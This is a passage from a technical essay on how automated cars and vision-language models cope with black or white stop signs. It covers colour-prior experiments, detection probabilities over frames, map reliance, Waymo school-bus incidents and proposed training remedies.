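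Three vision-language models answered two questions about each picture. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", they gave the altered colour correctly 82–84 per cent of the time, almost as often as they named the colour of a normal object. The picture should not have affected their answers to "What color are most strawberries?", but accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent with normal pictures to 38–47 per cent with recoloured ones.

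Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* with five models and 469 of the recoloured objects, asking what colour each object "usually" is. The table gives both studies' results for the usual colour and each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Year | Model | Normal picture | Recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 84.2% | 37.9% |
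| 2025 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| 2025 | Janus-Pro, 7 billion | 84.5% | 43.3% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| 2026 | LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| 2026 | PaliGemma, 3 billion | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| 2026 | PaliGemma, 10 billion | 93.0% | 44.6% |

The larger version did better in both model families that Lietzow and colleagues tested at two sizes. All these models are small by current standards, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

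The effect extends beyond colour. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had two models complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". They chose cases in which each model favoured the common-sense ending from the text alone. When shown a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, or a similarly odd scene, the models kept to the common-sense ending only 27 and 24 per cent of the time.

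These results are mildly encouraging for black stop signs, because the models mostly reported an object's actual colour instead of its usual one. But every colour question named the object, so the models never had to recognise a blue strawberry as a strawberry. Recognition is the difficult step with a stop sign. If a model identified the sign but wrongly said that stop signs are usually black, the mistake would do no harm.

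### The contest between seen and remembered colour

A vision-language model processes a picture and a question through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into an answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted the output of each earlier layer, to find out what the answer would have been at that point.

When LLaVA-NeXT was shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, but "blue" overtook it near the end. Across all the recoloured objects, the leading answer changed at least once in 58 per cent of cases for LLaVA-NeXT, 25 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent for Janus-Pro. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, "blue" was ahead by the middle layers and "red" rarely overtook it.

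To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues ran each model twice on the same recoloured picture, once with each question, and copied one component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changed, that component carried information that mattered to the decision. The most important components were attention heads, which move information between parts of the input. Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

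Next, they disabled the heads that promoted the switch between answers. This changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers that had correctly given the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of those that had correctly given the colour in the picture. They concluded that these models report what is in the picture by default and need a small set of late components to use remembered knowledge.

The two studies seem to disagree about the order. The 2025 study found that memory dominates first and vision later, while the 2026 study found the reverse. Part of the difference may come from the choice of examples. In the 2026 study, Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so the model had always answered from memory when the question called for it. The 2025 study included the many cases in which the picture determined the answer. The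 methods also differ, because reading out a provisional answer at each layer does not show which components caused the final one. Both studies place the decisive stage in the later layers.

The finding raises the possibility that a car's model has learned what a stop sign requires but fails to use that knowledge when a sign looks wrong. The conflict would be milder than in these experiments, however, because a black octagon marked STOP doesn't contradict the answer "stop" the way a picture of a blue strawberry contradicts the answer "red".

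### Tests that include signs

Visual CounterFact probably contains no stop signs. The preview on its public dataset page, *Visual Counterfact*, lists 100 objects alphabetically, from an American chameleon to a camel, with no road signs among them. The dataset's objects come from a list of common things and two image collections. The larger collection, ImageNet, has a category for street signs but none for stop signs. The eight replacement colours are brown, orange, purple, green, blue, red, pink and yellow, so the set can't show what happens when an object loses all its colour.

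Teker and colleagues tested only one recoloured stop sign, a green sign with the word STOP made with an image generator. They measured whether CLIP matched it better to a description of the word or to a description of the colour. The colour description scored 0.83 and the word description 0.17. For a red EXIT sign, the word description scored 0.99 and the colour description 0.001. The researchers suggest that words dominate on signs with prominent text, and colour dominates where it covers a large, vivid area.

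If the temperature was 0.01, the result for the green sign reflects a difference in similarity of only about 0.016. The two descriptions did not test what kind of sign CLIP took it to be, so CLIP might well have scored "a stop sign" above "a speed limit sign" given that choice. A black sign could be easier for CLIP to recognise than a green one because it has no vivid colour to compete with the word, but this is a guess based on one generated image and tests on coloured words.

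Models that answer in sentences are more flexible, but their answers depend on the phrasing of the question. Teker and colleagues tried many ways of asking Qwen2-VL for the ink colour of a word, and its accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent. A developer would therefore have to test the exact question that the car's software will use. Other writing beside the road can also mislead a model that relies heavily on text.

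Results on signs in their normal colours vary with the difficulty of the sign. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested general-purpose models, with no special training, on complex signs such as those that give directions or lane rules. The best model, with 78 billion parameters, described 68.0 per cent of them correctly. A stop sign is much simpler. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), many small models appeared to recognise simulated road signs about as well as people did, and the Qwen models performed steadily up to 30 metres. That is less than the roughly 46 metres a car needs to stop from 25 miles per hour.

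Speed could also be a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that, on one high-end graphics card, the fine-tuned CLIP classified 294 sign images a second, LLaVA eight, and BLIP-2, another vision-language model, four. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers nearly three metres in the quarter of a second BLIP-2 takes to classify an image. A car's own computer may well be slower than that card.

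## From a missed sign to a missed stop

Most of the experiments so far scored one answer to one image. A car approaching a junction takes dozens of images of the same sign, and it may also be guided by a map, a painted line, other traffic and a human driver. The car can therefore still stop when the software misreads many of the images, but it may not be able to stop in time if the software recognises the sign only in the last few.

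### Many frames of one sign

If a detector has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a stop sign in a single frame of the car's video, it has a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Over ten independent frames, the chance of missing the sign in every one is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 0.028, so the detector would recognise about 97 of every 100 signs in at least one frame.

The assumption of independence fails for black stop signs, because the red is missing from every frame. In an extreme case with the same average, the detector recognises 30 per cent of black stop signs in every frame, perhaps because those signs have broad white borders, and never recognises the rest. It still succeeds on 30 per cent of frames, but it misses 70 per cent of the signs, however many frames it processes. A real detector probably falls between the two cases, since a black sign's corners and letters become clearer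 as the car approaches.

Treating the frames as independent gives an absurd result over a whole approach. At 20 frames a second, a common rate for car cameras, ten frames last half a second. A car at 30 miles per hour takes 3.7 seconds to cover 50 metres and records about 75 frames. If those frames were independent, the detector would miss the sign less than once in 100 billion approaches.

The miss rate also depends on how the software combines frames. The tracker that Møgelmose and colleagues used on American signs accepted a sign only after three detections in a row. With a 30 per cent chance of detection per frame and ten independent frames, the chance of getting three in a row is only about 15.5 per cent. The detector therefore misses 84 per cent of signs under this rule, compared with 2.8 per cent when one detection is enough. Engineers add such rules to suppress false detections, but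 they increase misses most for signs that the detector only just recognises.

### How soon the car has to recognise the sign

A car moving at speed v travels v × t during a delay of t seconds, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a rate a. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, it travels 6.7 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, adds another 30 metres. The car therefore has to recognise the sign about 37 metres before the stopping point.

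The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. The last two columns show how large a standard 30-inch sign would appear at that distance through the camera used in the earlier examples.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Width of sign | Height of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26.4 m | 58 pixels | 19 pixels |
| 30 mph | 36.7 m | 42 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 35 mph | 48.6 m | 31 pixels | 10 pixels |
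| 45 mph | 77.5 m | 20 pixels | 7 pixels |

On a 25 mph street, a stop sign's outline and letters are fairly large by the last moment for ordinary braking, so a recogniser that can use them can identify the sign in time without relying on red. At 45 mph, the letters are seven pixels high at that point, and colour matters much more. Black stop signs stand mostly in private developments, where slow traffic makes them easier to recognise in time.

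The later a car recognises a stop sign, the harder it has to brake. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that first recognises the sign at 25 metres has to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, which is unpleasant but possible. At 15 metres, it would have to brake at 10.8 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

### Cars that store a detected sign

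Some production cars keep a sign in memory after the camera stops detecting it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* while testing whether printed stickers could hide signs from commercial systems. They tested four of these five models, from the 2023 and 2024 model years: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't identify which four, to protect the manufacturers. Two of the four cars could recognize stop signs, and three could recognize speed-limit signs.

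To test memory, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the spot where it had been. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it, but three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only when they passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

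The result is less general for stop signs. Of the two cars that could detect them, one kept the sign on its display until it had passed the sign's location, and the other removed it earlier in every run. The researchers tested each combination only three times. They also relied on the dashboard display to judge whether a car had retained the sign, so the test doesn't show whether any car would have braked.

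With this kind of memory, a detector's occasional successes matter more. The approach can be divided into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the detector has a probability x of missing the sign throughout any one stretch, and the stretches are independent, the car misses the sign altogether with probability x^m. A sign is normally in view for two to five seconds and the cars needed at most a second to store it, so Wang and colleagues take m to be between 2 and 5. If x is 0.5 and m is 5, the car misses about 3 per cent of signs.

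This calculation is the same as the ten-frame one, with stretches in place of frames, and a colour failure undermines it in the same way. The car can store a single recognition until it reaches the junction, but only if the detector recognises the black octagon at least once.

Wang and colleagues also applied a version of this formula to older sticker attacks on research detectors, measured over the last 30 metres before a stop sign. One set of stickers hid the sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average. But under the formula, those stickers had only a 6.6 per cent chance of hiding the sign from a car with spatial memory, largely because the detector recognised it in 90 per cent of frames from 5 to 10 metres away.

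Those frames would come too late, because the stickers hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, and a car doing 30 miles per hour would have to brake at 6.8 metres per second squared to stop from there. Wang and colleagues count a stop sign as recognised if the car displays it at any time before passing it, so their 6.6 per cent is a rate of missed signs. The rate of missed stops at 30 miles per hour would be far higher. A black sign that a car recognises only at close range would also count as recognised, even if the car could not stop in time.

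The four cars recognised every unaltered sign in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, from at most about 50 metres away. At 30 miles per hour, that distance would leave a margin of about 13 metres, or one second. If a car took a second longer to recognise a black sign, it would have no margin left.

### Maps

A car can use a map to locate a stop sign that its cameras don't recognise. This works for a sign of any colour, as long as someone has recorded it on the map.

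Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has said it maps an area in detail, including its stop signs, lanes and kerbs, before operating there. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. In the 2020 talk that Electrek reported, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, warned the industry not to assume that detailed laser-scanned maps could support such features worldwide.

Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* feature relies mainly on the forward-facing cameras but also uses satellite positioning and map data, according to the owner's manual page of the same name. The page says that the feature is more accurate with the latest maps, but that even those leave out some stop signs. This driver-assistance feature works with cruise control or automatic steering, so the page doesn't describe Tesla's more advanced driving software.

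| | Mapped robotaxi | Camera-led feature |
|---|---|---|
| Black sign recorded on the map | Can stop without recognising it | May be able to, if its map includes the sign |
| Black sign missing from the map | Depends on the cameras and other sensors | Depends on the cameras |
| Temporary or newly installed sign | Same as a missing sign | Same, and Tesla warns that the car may not stop at temporary ones |
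| Person responsible | Nobody in the car; remote staff can advise | The driver |

The first row assumes that the software follows the map when it conflicts with the camera data. Neither company's public description is enough to confirm this. Software that always followed the map would stop for signs removed years ago, so engineers have a reason to let the camera data override the map.

The map itself may have been made from camera images. If a program relies on red to find the signs in those images, the map will lack the same black signs that the car misses, though a person checking the images would probably add them. Private estates are also less likely to have good coverage. Tesla says its feature works best on roads that Teslas use often, and few cars other than the residents' enter a gated estate.

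Temporary road changes remain difficult even for a fleet that has maps of its roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled software in up to 3,871 vehicles because it could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The recall shows that a well-surveyed road can change faster than the software can handle, though it doesn't prove that an old map misled the cars. A black stop sign put up last week by the owners of a private street would be a much smaller change of the same kind.

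### Road markings, junctions and cross traffic

A car can stop for a white line painted across the lane, whatever the colour of the sign. According to the Tesla manual, the car slows to a complete stop for a road marking alone, a stop sign alone or both together. It is also designed to stop at the end of a T-junction that appears on its map, with or without a sign, but it may not stop where there is no sign, line or map entry.

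A car that misses the sign at a crossroads may proceed as if it had priority. The manual describes this behavior for the through road of a T-junction with no traffic control, where the car continues straight without slowing. If a vehicle ahead stops for the sign, the car behind would stop too, but only while that vehicle is in the way.

Cross traffic gives an even later warning. If walls or hedges hide the other road until a car is 15 metres from the junction, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour will reach the junction 1.1 seconds later. Automatic emergency braking might prevent a collision or make it less severe, but it is designed to avoid other vehicles and would do nothing at an empty junction. Most missed stops on quiet streets would therefore cause no crash and go unreported.

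### The human supervisor

With driver-assistance software, the driver is the last safeguard. Tesla tells drivers that it is always their responsibility to decide whether to stop, and that the car won't slow down if the display shows no red stop line at the junction ahead. To catch a missed sign, a driver has to notice that the red line hasn't appeared.

Under the highway designers' assumptions used earlier, a driver needs about 60 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, but the software in the calculation above can start braking as late as 37 metres away. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself may therefore find out too late for a comfortable stop. An alert driver who reacts within one second could still stop from 37 metres by braking at 3.9 metres per second squared.

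Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that Tesla began giving robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, but that the version of its driving system that it sells to drivers still needs their "active supervision".

Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company's safety chief told the Senate these workers give guidance but do not drive. This could help with an odd-looking sign if the software detects something and flags it as uncertain, but the car would not send a question if the software classified a black octagon as background.

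### False stops and passed school buses

No published report appears to describe a car running a stop sign because the sign was blue, black or white. This is only weak evidence that such signs are safe for automated cars, because the signs are rare and a car that rolls through one on an empty street leaves no record.

In two well-known incidents, cars made the opposite error and detected a stop sign where there was no real one. In 2020 a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, and in 2024 Waymo cars stopped for a man wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Neither incident is much evidence about the role of colour, because a single drive past a restaurant isn't enough to determine which feature of its logo misled the software, and the T-shirt had a fairly accurate picture of a stop sign in an unusual place.

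They do show a drawback of making a recogniser more tolerant. Spatial memory preserves false detections as well as true ones. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a false sign with a 50 per cent chance of being detected in each of five stretches has a 97 per cent chance of entering memory. Lowering the confidence threshold to catch black stop signs will probably also cause more stops for logos and T-shirts.

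The most serious incidents concern school buses. American school buses swing out an arm with a small stop sign while children get on or off, and other traffic must stop and wait. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past the extended arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened the federal investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

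NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. A software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. While a car was stopping or waiting for a bus, the software could now calculate that the car was in the bus's way and move it to clear the path. On this account, the car stopped correctly and then wrongly decided to drive on. The filing doesn't mention colour or a failure to recognise the sign. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

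Violations continued after the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. Some came after a four-hour test in December for which the district lent Waymo seven different buses. The district's transport director complained that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A driver at an ordinary stop sign stops and then goes when the way is clear, but the same red octagon on a school bus means waiting until the arm folds away. A program can therefore recognise the octagon perfectly and still break the law.

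The best-documented case is from 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. The car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it while it was loading. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

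In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation of the earlier cases doesn't fit the videos, many of which show cars passing a bus without visibly stopping or even slowing. If Koopman is right, some cars may not have recognised the bus or its signals at all. In February 2026, Waymo's safety chief told senators that the company was collecting data with the school district on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. That remark is compatible with a recognition failure, and would point to flashing lights rather than the colour of a sign.

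In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Investigators have not yet established what caused those later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The regulators' documents so far contain no evidence that any of these incidents was a colour failure.

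### Collecting rare stop signs from cars on the road

A company with many cars on the road can search for the signs that its software handles badly. Karpathy described how Tesla did this in 2020, using stop signs half hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts that engineers noticed the boxes the software drew around such signs flickering on and off. They trained a small model on the few examples they had and sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands, which the engineers used to retrain the main system.

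Tesla also divided its test images of stop signs by type of difficulty. According to *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), which contains notes on the same talk, engineers separately scored signs in heavy rain or snow, heavily hidden signs and tilted signs, and worked on each group in turn. The notes give no examples of unusual colours.

Tesla's current practice is harder to establish. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, an undated outside account by codecompass00, describes hundreds of small programs that can run on one car, each looking for one kind of rare scene. It gives the hypothetical example of a team looking for bizarre traffic signs, which does not show whether Tesla has ever looked for black octagons.

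The 2020 method would work better for black signs that the detector partly recognises, because these produce a flickering box that engineers can search for. A sign that the detector never recognises produces no box, so engineers could instead look for places where drivers regularly come to a full stop although the software has detected no reason to. Many of those stops would be for parking spaces, gates and driveways, so someone would still have to sort through the pictures.

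## Making recognition less dependent on colour

Photographs of black stop signs are rare, but developers can make as many as they need by recolouring photographs of red ones. Developers can also add separate checks for shape and wording, combine several networks, or use written descriptions of signs in training. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a black-and-white stop sign, so we have to infer how well they would work from tests on other kinds of altered image.

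### Training on recoloured copies

The simplest remedy is to train the network on extra copies of each stop sign in other colours, all still labelled "stop". In the two-cue example, pairing every image with a copy whose colour signal is reversed makes the training updates to the colour weight cancel, so the network puts all its weight on shape. Greyscale copies add weight to shape but leave some on colour, so the network can still use red when it is present.

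Training on recoloured copies of photographs takes somewhat longer but doesn't slow the software in the car. Turning a whole photograph grey is easy, but a network could learn to use shape in grey photographs and go on using red in coloured ones. Recolouring only the face of the sign is probably better, since a real black stop sign stands in a coloured street, but this requires marking the sign's outline in every photograph. To imitate a black-on-white sign, the developer also has to swap light and dark. Other signs need recolouring too, because otherwise the network could learn that any oddly coloured sign means stop.

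The copies should also resemble the signs the car will meet. The earlier test with shuffled colours suggested that blue and green copies alone may not prepare a detector for a black sign.

Training on altered images can make a network worse at handling a different kind of alteration. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested nine common defences against images designed to mislead sign classifiers. One defence, adding blur and noise to the training images, lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on German signs by 6.5 points for ordinary images and by 23.3 points for signs with misleading shadows. Recolouring might not do similar damage, but a developer would have to test for this.

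### Separate checks for colour, shape and wording

Another approach is to measure each cue separately and then combine the results. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed a system of this kind in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*. It uses programs called extractors, each of which measures one property and lists the signs that have it. An extractor that found red would list "stop" and "do not enter", and one that found an octagon would list only "stop". The system accepts only a sign that appears on every list.

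That rule rejects a black-and-white stop sign, because "stop" isn't on the list for black or white. Looser rules would accept it. The table shows how four rules would treat three signs if a system had extractors for colour, shape and wording, and each worked perfectly whenever its cue was visible.

| Cues that must match a stop sign | Red stop sign, word too distant to read | Black-and-white stop sign, word readable | Red octagon with another word |
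|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Any two | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Shape and word | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Any one | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last rule is useless in practice because it would accept every red yield sign. "Any two" looks like the best compromise. It accepts a red sign as soon as the outline is clear, but a black one only once the word is also readable, so the car would recognise the black sign later. It would also accept a red advertisement containing the word "stop".

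How well a wording extractor would work depends on the light. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, photographed signs from a moving vehicle in Virginia and North Carolina. By day, letters were most legible on blue and brown signs with white text, and they suggest using white letters on dark backgrounds more often. This is encouraging for white-on-black stop signs, although the study didn't include any. Legibility was poor at night, partly because the cameras produced blurred images.

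Eykholt and colleagues built only the colour extractor and ran it alongside an ordinary classifier. The extractor locates the sign, labels each pixel red, blue or yellow by nearest hue, and takes a weighted vote of the pixels. If the classifier's answer isn't on the list of signs for the winning colour, the system returns no answer, which can signal that a person should check the image.

To test it, they slightly altered photographs of stop signs, changing each pixel value by at most 8, until the classifier took them for blue or yellow signs. The extractor still found red in 93.5 per cent of the images classified as blue signs and 95.3 per cent of those classified as yellow, so the system could reject the false labels. Adding the extractor left accuracy on ordinary German signs unchanged at 97.51 per cent.

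The same extractor could make the system reject a black stop sign that the classifier had recognised correctly. The extractor has to label every sign red, blue or yellow, even one whose face has no hue, and Eykholt and colleagues found that it tended to label very dark images blue. "Stop" isn't on the list of blue signs, so the system would return no answer.

They avoided this problem with white signs by putting them on all three lists. Adding "stop" to all three would let the system accept the black sign, and it could still detect the error when the classifier labelled a red stop sign as a blue sign. But it could no longer detect the error when the classifier labelled a blue or yellow sign as a stop sign, so it would make more false stops. The change also wouldn't help if the classifier labelled a black-on-white stop sign as a speed limit sign, because American speed limit signs are white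 and already on every list.

### Voting among several networks

A developer can also run several different networks and combine their outputs by voting, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combines three networks trained on the same German signs. The system multiplies each network's probability for a sign by that network's weight, adds the results and picks the sign with the highest total.

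The weights depend on how dangerous each network's mistakes are. Gao and colleagues assigned 10 points to a serious confusion, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80, 1 point to a minor one and none to a harmless one. They multiplied each score by how often the network made that mistake on half of the test images, then added up the results to get its risk. A network with half the risk of another gets twice the weight. They then tested the system on the other half of the test images, about 6,300.

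| System | Weight | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.126 | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 0.301 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.573 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Weighted vote | – | 98.40% | 11 |

The vote classified about 17 more images correctly than the best single network, but it required running three networks on every image. When the researchers divided the test images differently, the number of serious errors fell only from 16 to 14, so the benefit is real but probably small. A simple majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone.

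Voting helps much less when all the networks have the same weakness. The vote's total for "stop" is a weighted average of the three networks' probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If all three depend on red and give a black-on-white stop sign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for "stop" and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 for "speed limit", the vote gives 0.23 for "stop" and 0.67 for "speed limit", and "speed limit" would still win with any other weights.

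Gao and colleagues saw a similar limit when they slightly altered the test images to mislead the networks. Under the stronger of two methods, the three networks' accuracy fell to between 47 and 57 per cent, and voting raised it only to 62 per cent. The networks in the committee that won the German competition also had a shared weakness in recognising overexposed yellow signs.

Replacing one of the three networks with one trained in greyscale would give the vote more variety. But with AlexNet's place and weight, the new network would be outvoted on the black-on-white sign even if it gave "stop" a probability of 0.95. The weights come from a test on standard signs, so a network that is slightly worse on those and much better on black ones would get too little influence. A developer would have to include non-standard signs when setting the weights.

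### Training with written descriptions

LAMDA, the method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in August 2026, uses language to guide the training of an ordinary sign classifier. A vision-language model first writes a one-sentence description of each training sign, covering its shape, colours, border and any text. A text encoder like the one in CLIP then converts the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

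L = L_label + λ L_description + μ L_name

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second is smaller when the network's internal representation of an image is close to the description of the correct sign and far from the other descriptions. The third trains the network on which signs have similar names, so confusing two speed limits counts as a smaller error than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The researchers got the best overall results with λ and μ both set to 1. They discard the text after training, so the car runs a standard classifier at normal speed.

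MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on German and American signs with interference from shadows, patches of light or printed stickers. LAMDA was the only one of ten defences that improved accuracy in every combination.

| Test | Network | Standard training | With LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, shadows | ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| German signs, natural light | Swin-T | 75.6% | 76.6% |
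| American signs, natural light | ResNet-34 | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| American signs, natural light | ViT-B/16 | 43.3% | 44.7% |

The largest gains, 12.5 and 13.2 percentage points, are in the first and third rows, but some gains were close to one point, as in the other two. The content of the descriptions seems to matter, because replacing them with irrelevant text made ResNet-18 perform worse than it did with standard training. In a small test with stickers on a real speed limit sign, the four networks together classified 12 of 16 photographs correctly with LAMDA and 6 without it.

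The results on undisturbed German signs are harder to accept. Adding the reported gains to the starting figures puts all four networks at 99.99 per cent, above the 2018 record of 99.71 per cent. It would be strange for four different designs to reach the same near-perfect score.

Shadows and natural light affect a sign differently from a change of paint. The simulated shadows darken part of the sign but preserve its colour information, so the shaded part of a red sign is still dark red, whereas a black sign has no red at all.

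LAMDA might even strengthen the link between stop signs and red, because its example description of a stop sign is "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop". The word "octagonal" could draw the network towards shape, but "red" also ties it to colour. A developer could leave colour out of the descriptions or add some for black and white versions, but the researchers didn't test either.

### The risk of more false stops

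There is a good case against making recognisers ignore colour, because red has a meaning on the road and helps software reject things that merely look like stop signs. The 2019 colour extractor worked because red separated real stop signs from blue and yellow ones. In the older Spanish experiments, detectors that searched for edges produced far more false detections than those that searched for colour.

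A false stop can be dangerous, since a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind. On the scale that Gao and colleagues used, mistaking a 60 km/h sign for a stop sign is as serious as the reverse. But the scale is only a rough guide. It counts mistaking a stop sign for a general danger warning as harmless, even though a car that did so might not stop.

The objection is stronger because black stop signs are rare. Suppose that one stop sign in 10,000 is black, and that a more tolerant recogniser detects 90 per cent of the black ones instead of 30 per cent. For every 10,000 stop signs the car passes, it would miss 0.6 fewer on average. If it also made one extra false stop over the same distance, the change would be worthwhile only if a missed sign did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false stop. These figures are invented, but when black signs are rare, even a tiny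 increase in false stops could cancel the benefit.

The balance is different on an estate where every stop sign is black, because a resident may pass several on each trip. Traffic there is also usually slow, which makes a false stop less dangerous. Software could therefore accept weaker colour evidence on slow private streets than on a main road.

Relying on red also causes some false stops. Red logos are common beside roads, and a recogniser that gave more weight to the outline and the word would be less likely to mistake one for a stop sign. This change would not help with the T-shirt that stopped Waymo's cars, because the stop sign on it could be distinguished from a real one only by its position or by the person wearing the shirt.

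The objection therefore applies strongly to removing colour altogether, but much less to letting a clear octagon and a readable STOP outweigh the absence of red. When the cues disagree, the car could also slow down and scan the sign again before classifying it. Training with some greyscale copies suits this approach better than training with reversed colours, because it still lets the network use red as evidence.

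### Replacing the signs

Road owners could instead replace non-standard signs with red ones, which would help people and every make of car. The American manual's part on automated vehicles is reproduced in the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*. This part describes driving automation systems' "lack of tolerance" for non-uniform signs and signals as a limit of current technology, and lists "color perception of signs" among the difficulties. It gives no measurements and doesn't require road agencies to follow its advice. It recommends following standard design practices for signs that have no standard design, and the Californian version of the manual, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), repeats this.

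Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, tested several makes of car on motorways and local roads in Melbourne, Sydney and Auckland, and others on a test track. Austroads' *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* (2018) reports that departures from the standard sign designs were a key problem. The cars also mistook many advisory signs for compulsory ones and couldn't read electronic signs consistently. The summary doesn't mention stop signs or separate the effect of colour from that of other differences.

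Changing signs can be slow and expensive. In *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs*, Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden (2020) estimated that improving electronic signs would cost each jurisdiction between a million and tens of millions of dollars. They expected agencies to do most of the work through existing maintenance programmes. A painted stop sign should be much cheaper to replace because it has no electronics. SAE International's *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers* describes irregular sign placement and road markings as the obstacles to automated driving that are easiest to fix in the short term.

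This remedy is limited mainly by ownership, because black stop signs stand mostly in private developments and the federal standard doesn't apply to those that are always gated. Even where the standard does apply, a worn-out black sign may be replaced with another black one. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's edition of the manual lets an engineer replace a non-compliant sign with one of the same kind if a single compliant sign among its neighbours would confuse drivers. On a street full of black stop signs, that could delay the switch to red until someone replaces them all.

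Wherever the owners keep their black signs, residents' own cars, delivery vans and any robotaxi they let in will still have to recognise them.

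## Testing for unusual signs before deployment

If black stop signs remain on private streets, developers need to know how their cars respond to them before anyone drives those cars there. No company appears to have published a test programme for non-standard stop signs, but developers can design one using ordinary methods from software testing and statistics.

### Deciding on the right response

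Before the test, the developer should write down what the car ought to do at each sign, because an engineer who sees the result first may be tempted to call it acceptable. Three responses cover nearly every case: stop, slow down and ask for help, or ignore the sign.

| What the car meets | Intended response |
|---|---|
| White-on-black octagon marked STOP, facing the car at a junction | Stop |
| Black-on-white octagon marked STOP, facing the car at a junction | Stop |
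| Dark octagon at a junction, with leaves hiding the word | Slow down, look again and ask for help |
| Stop sign facing a side road | Ignore |
| Red octagonal logo on a restaurant | Ignore |

The first two rows involve a judgement. A black stop sign on a gated estate may have no legal force, but an unnecessary stop on a slow street takes a few seconds, while a missed stop could cause a crash.

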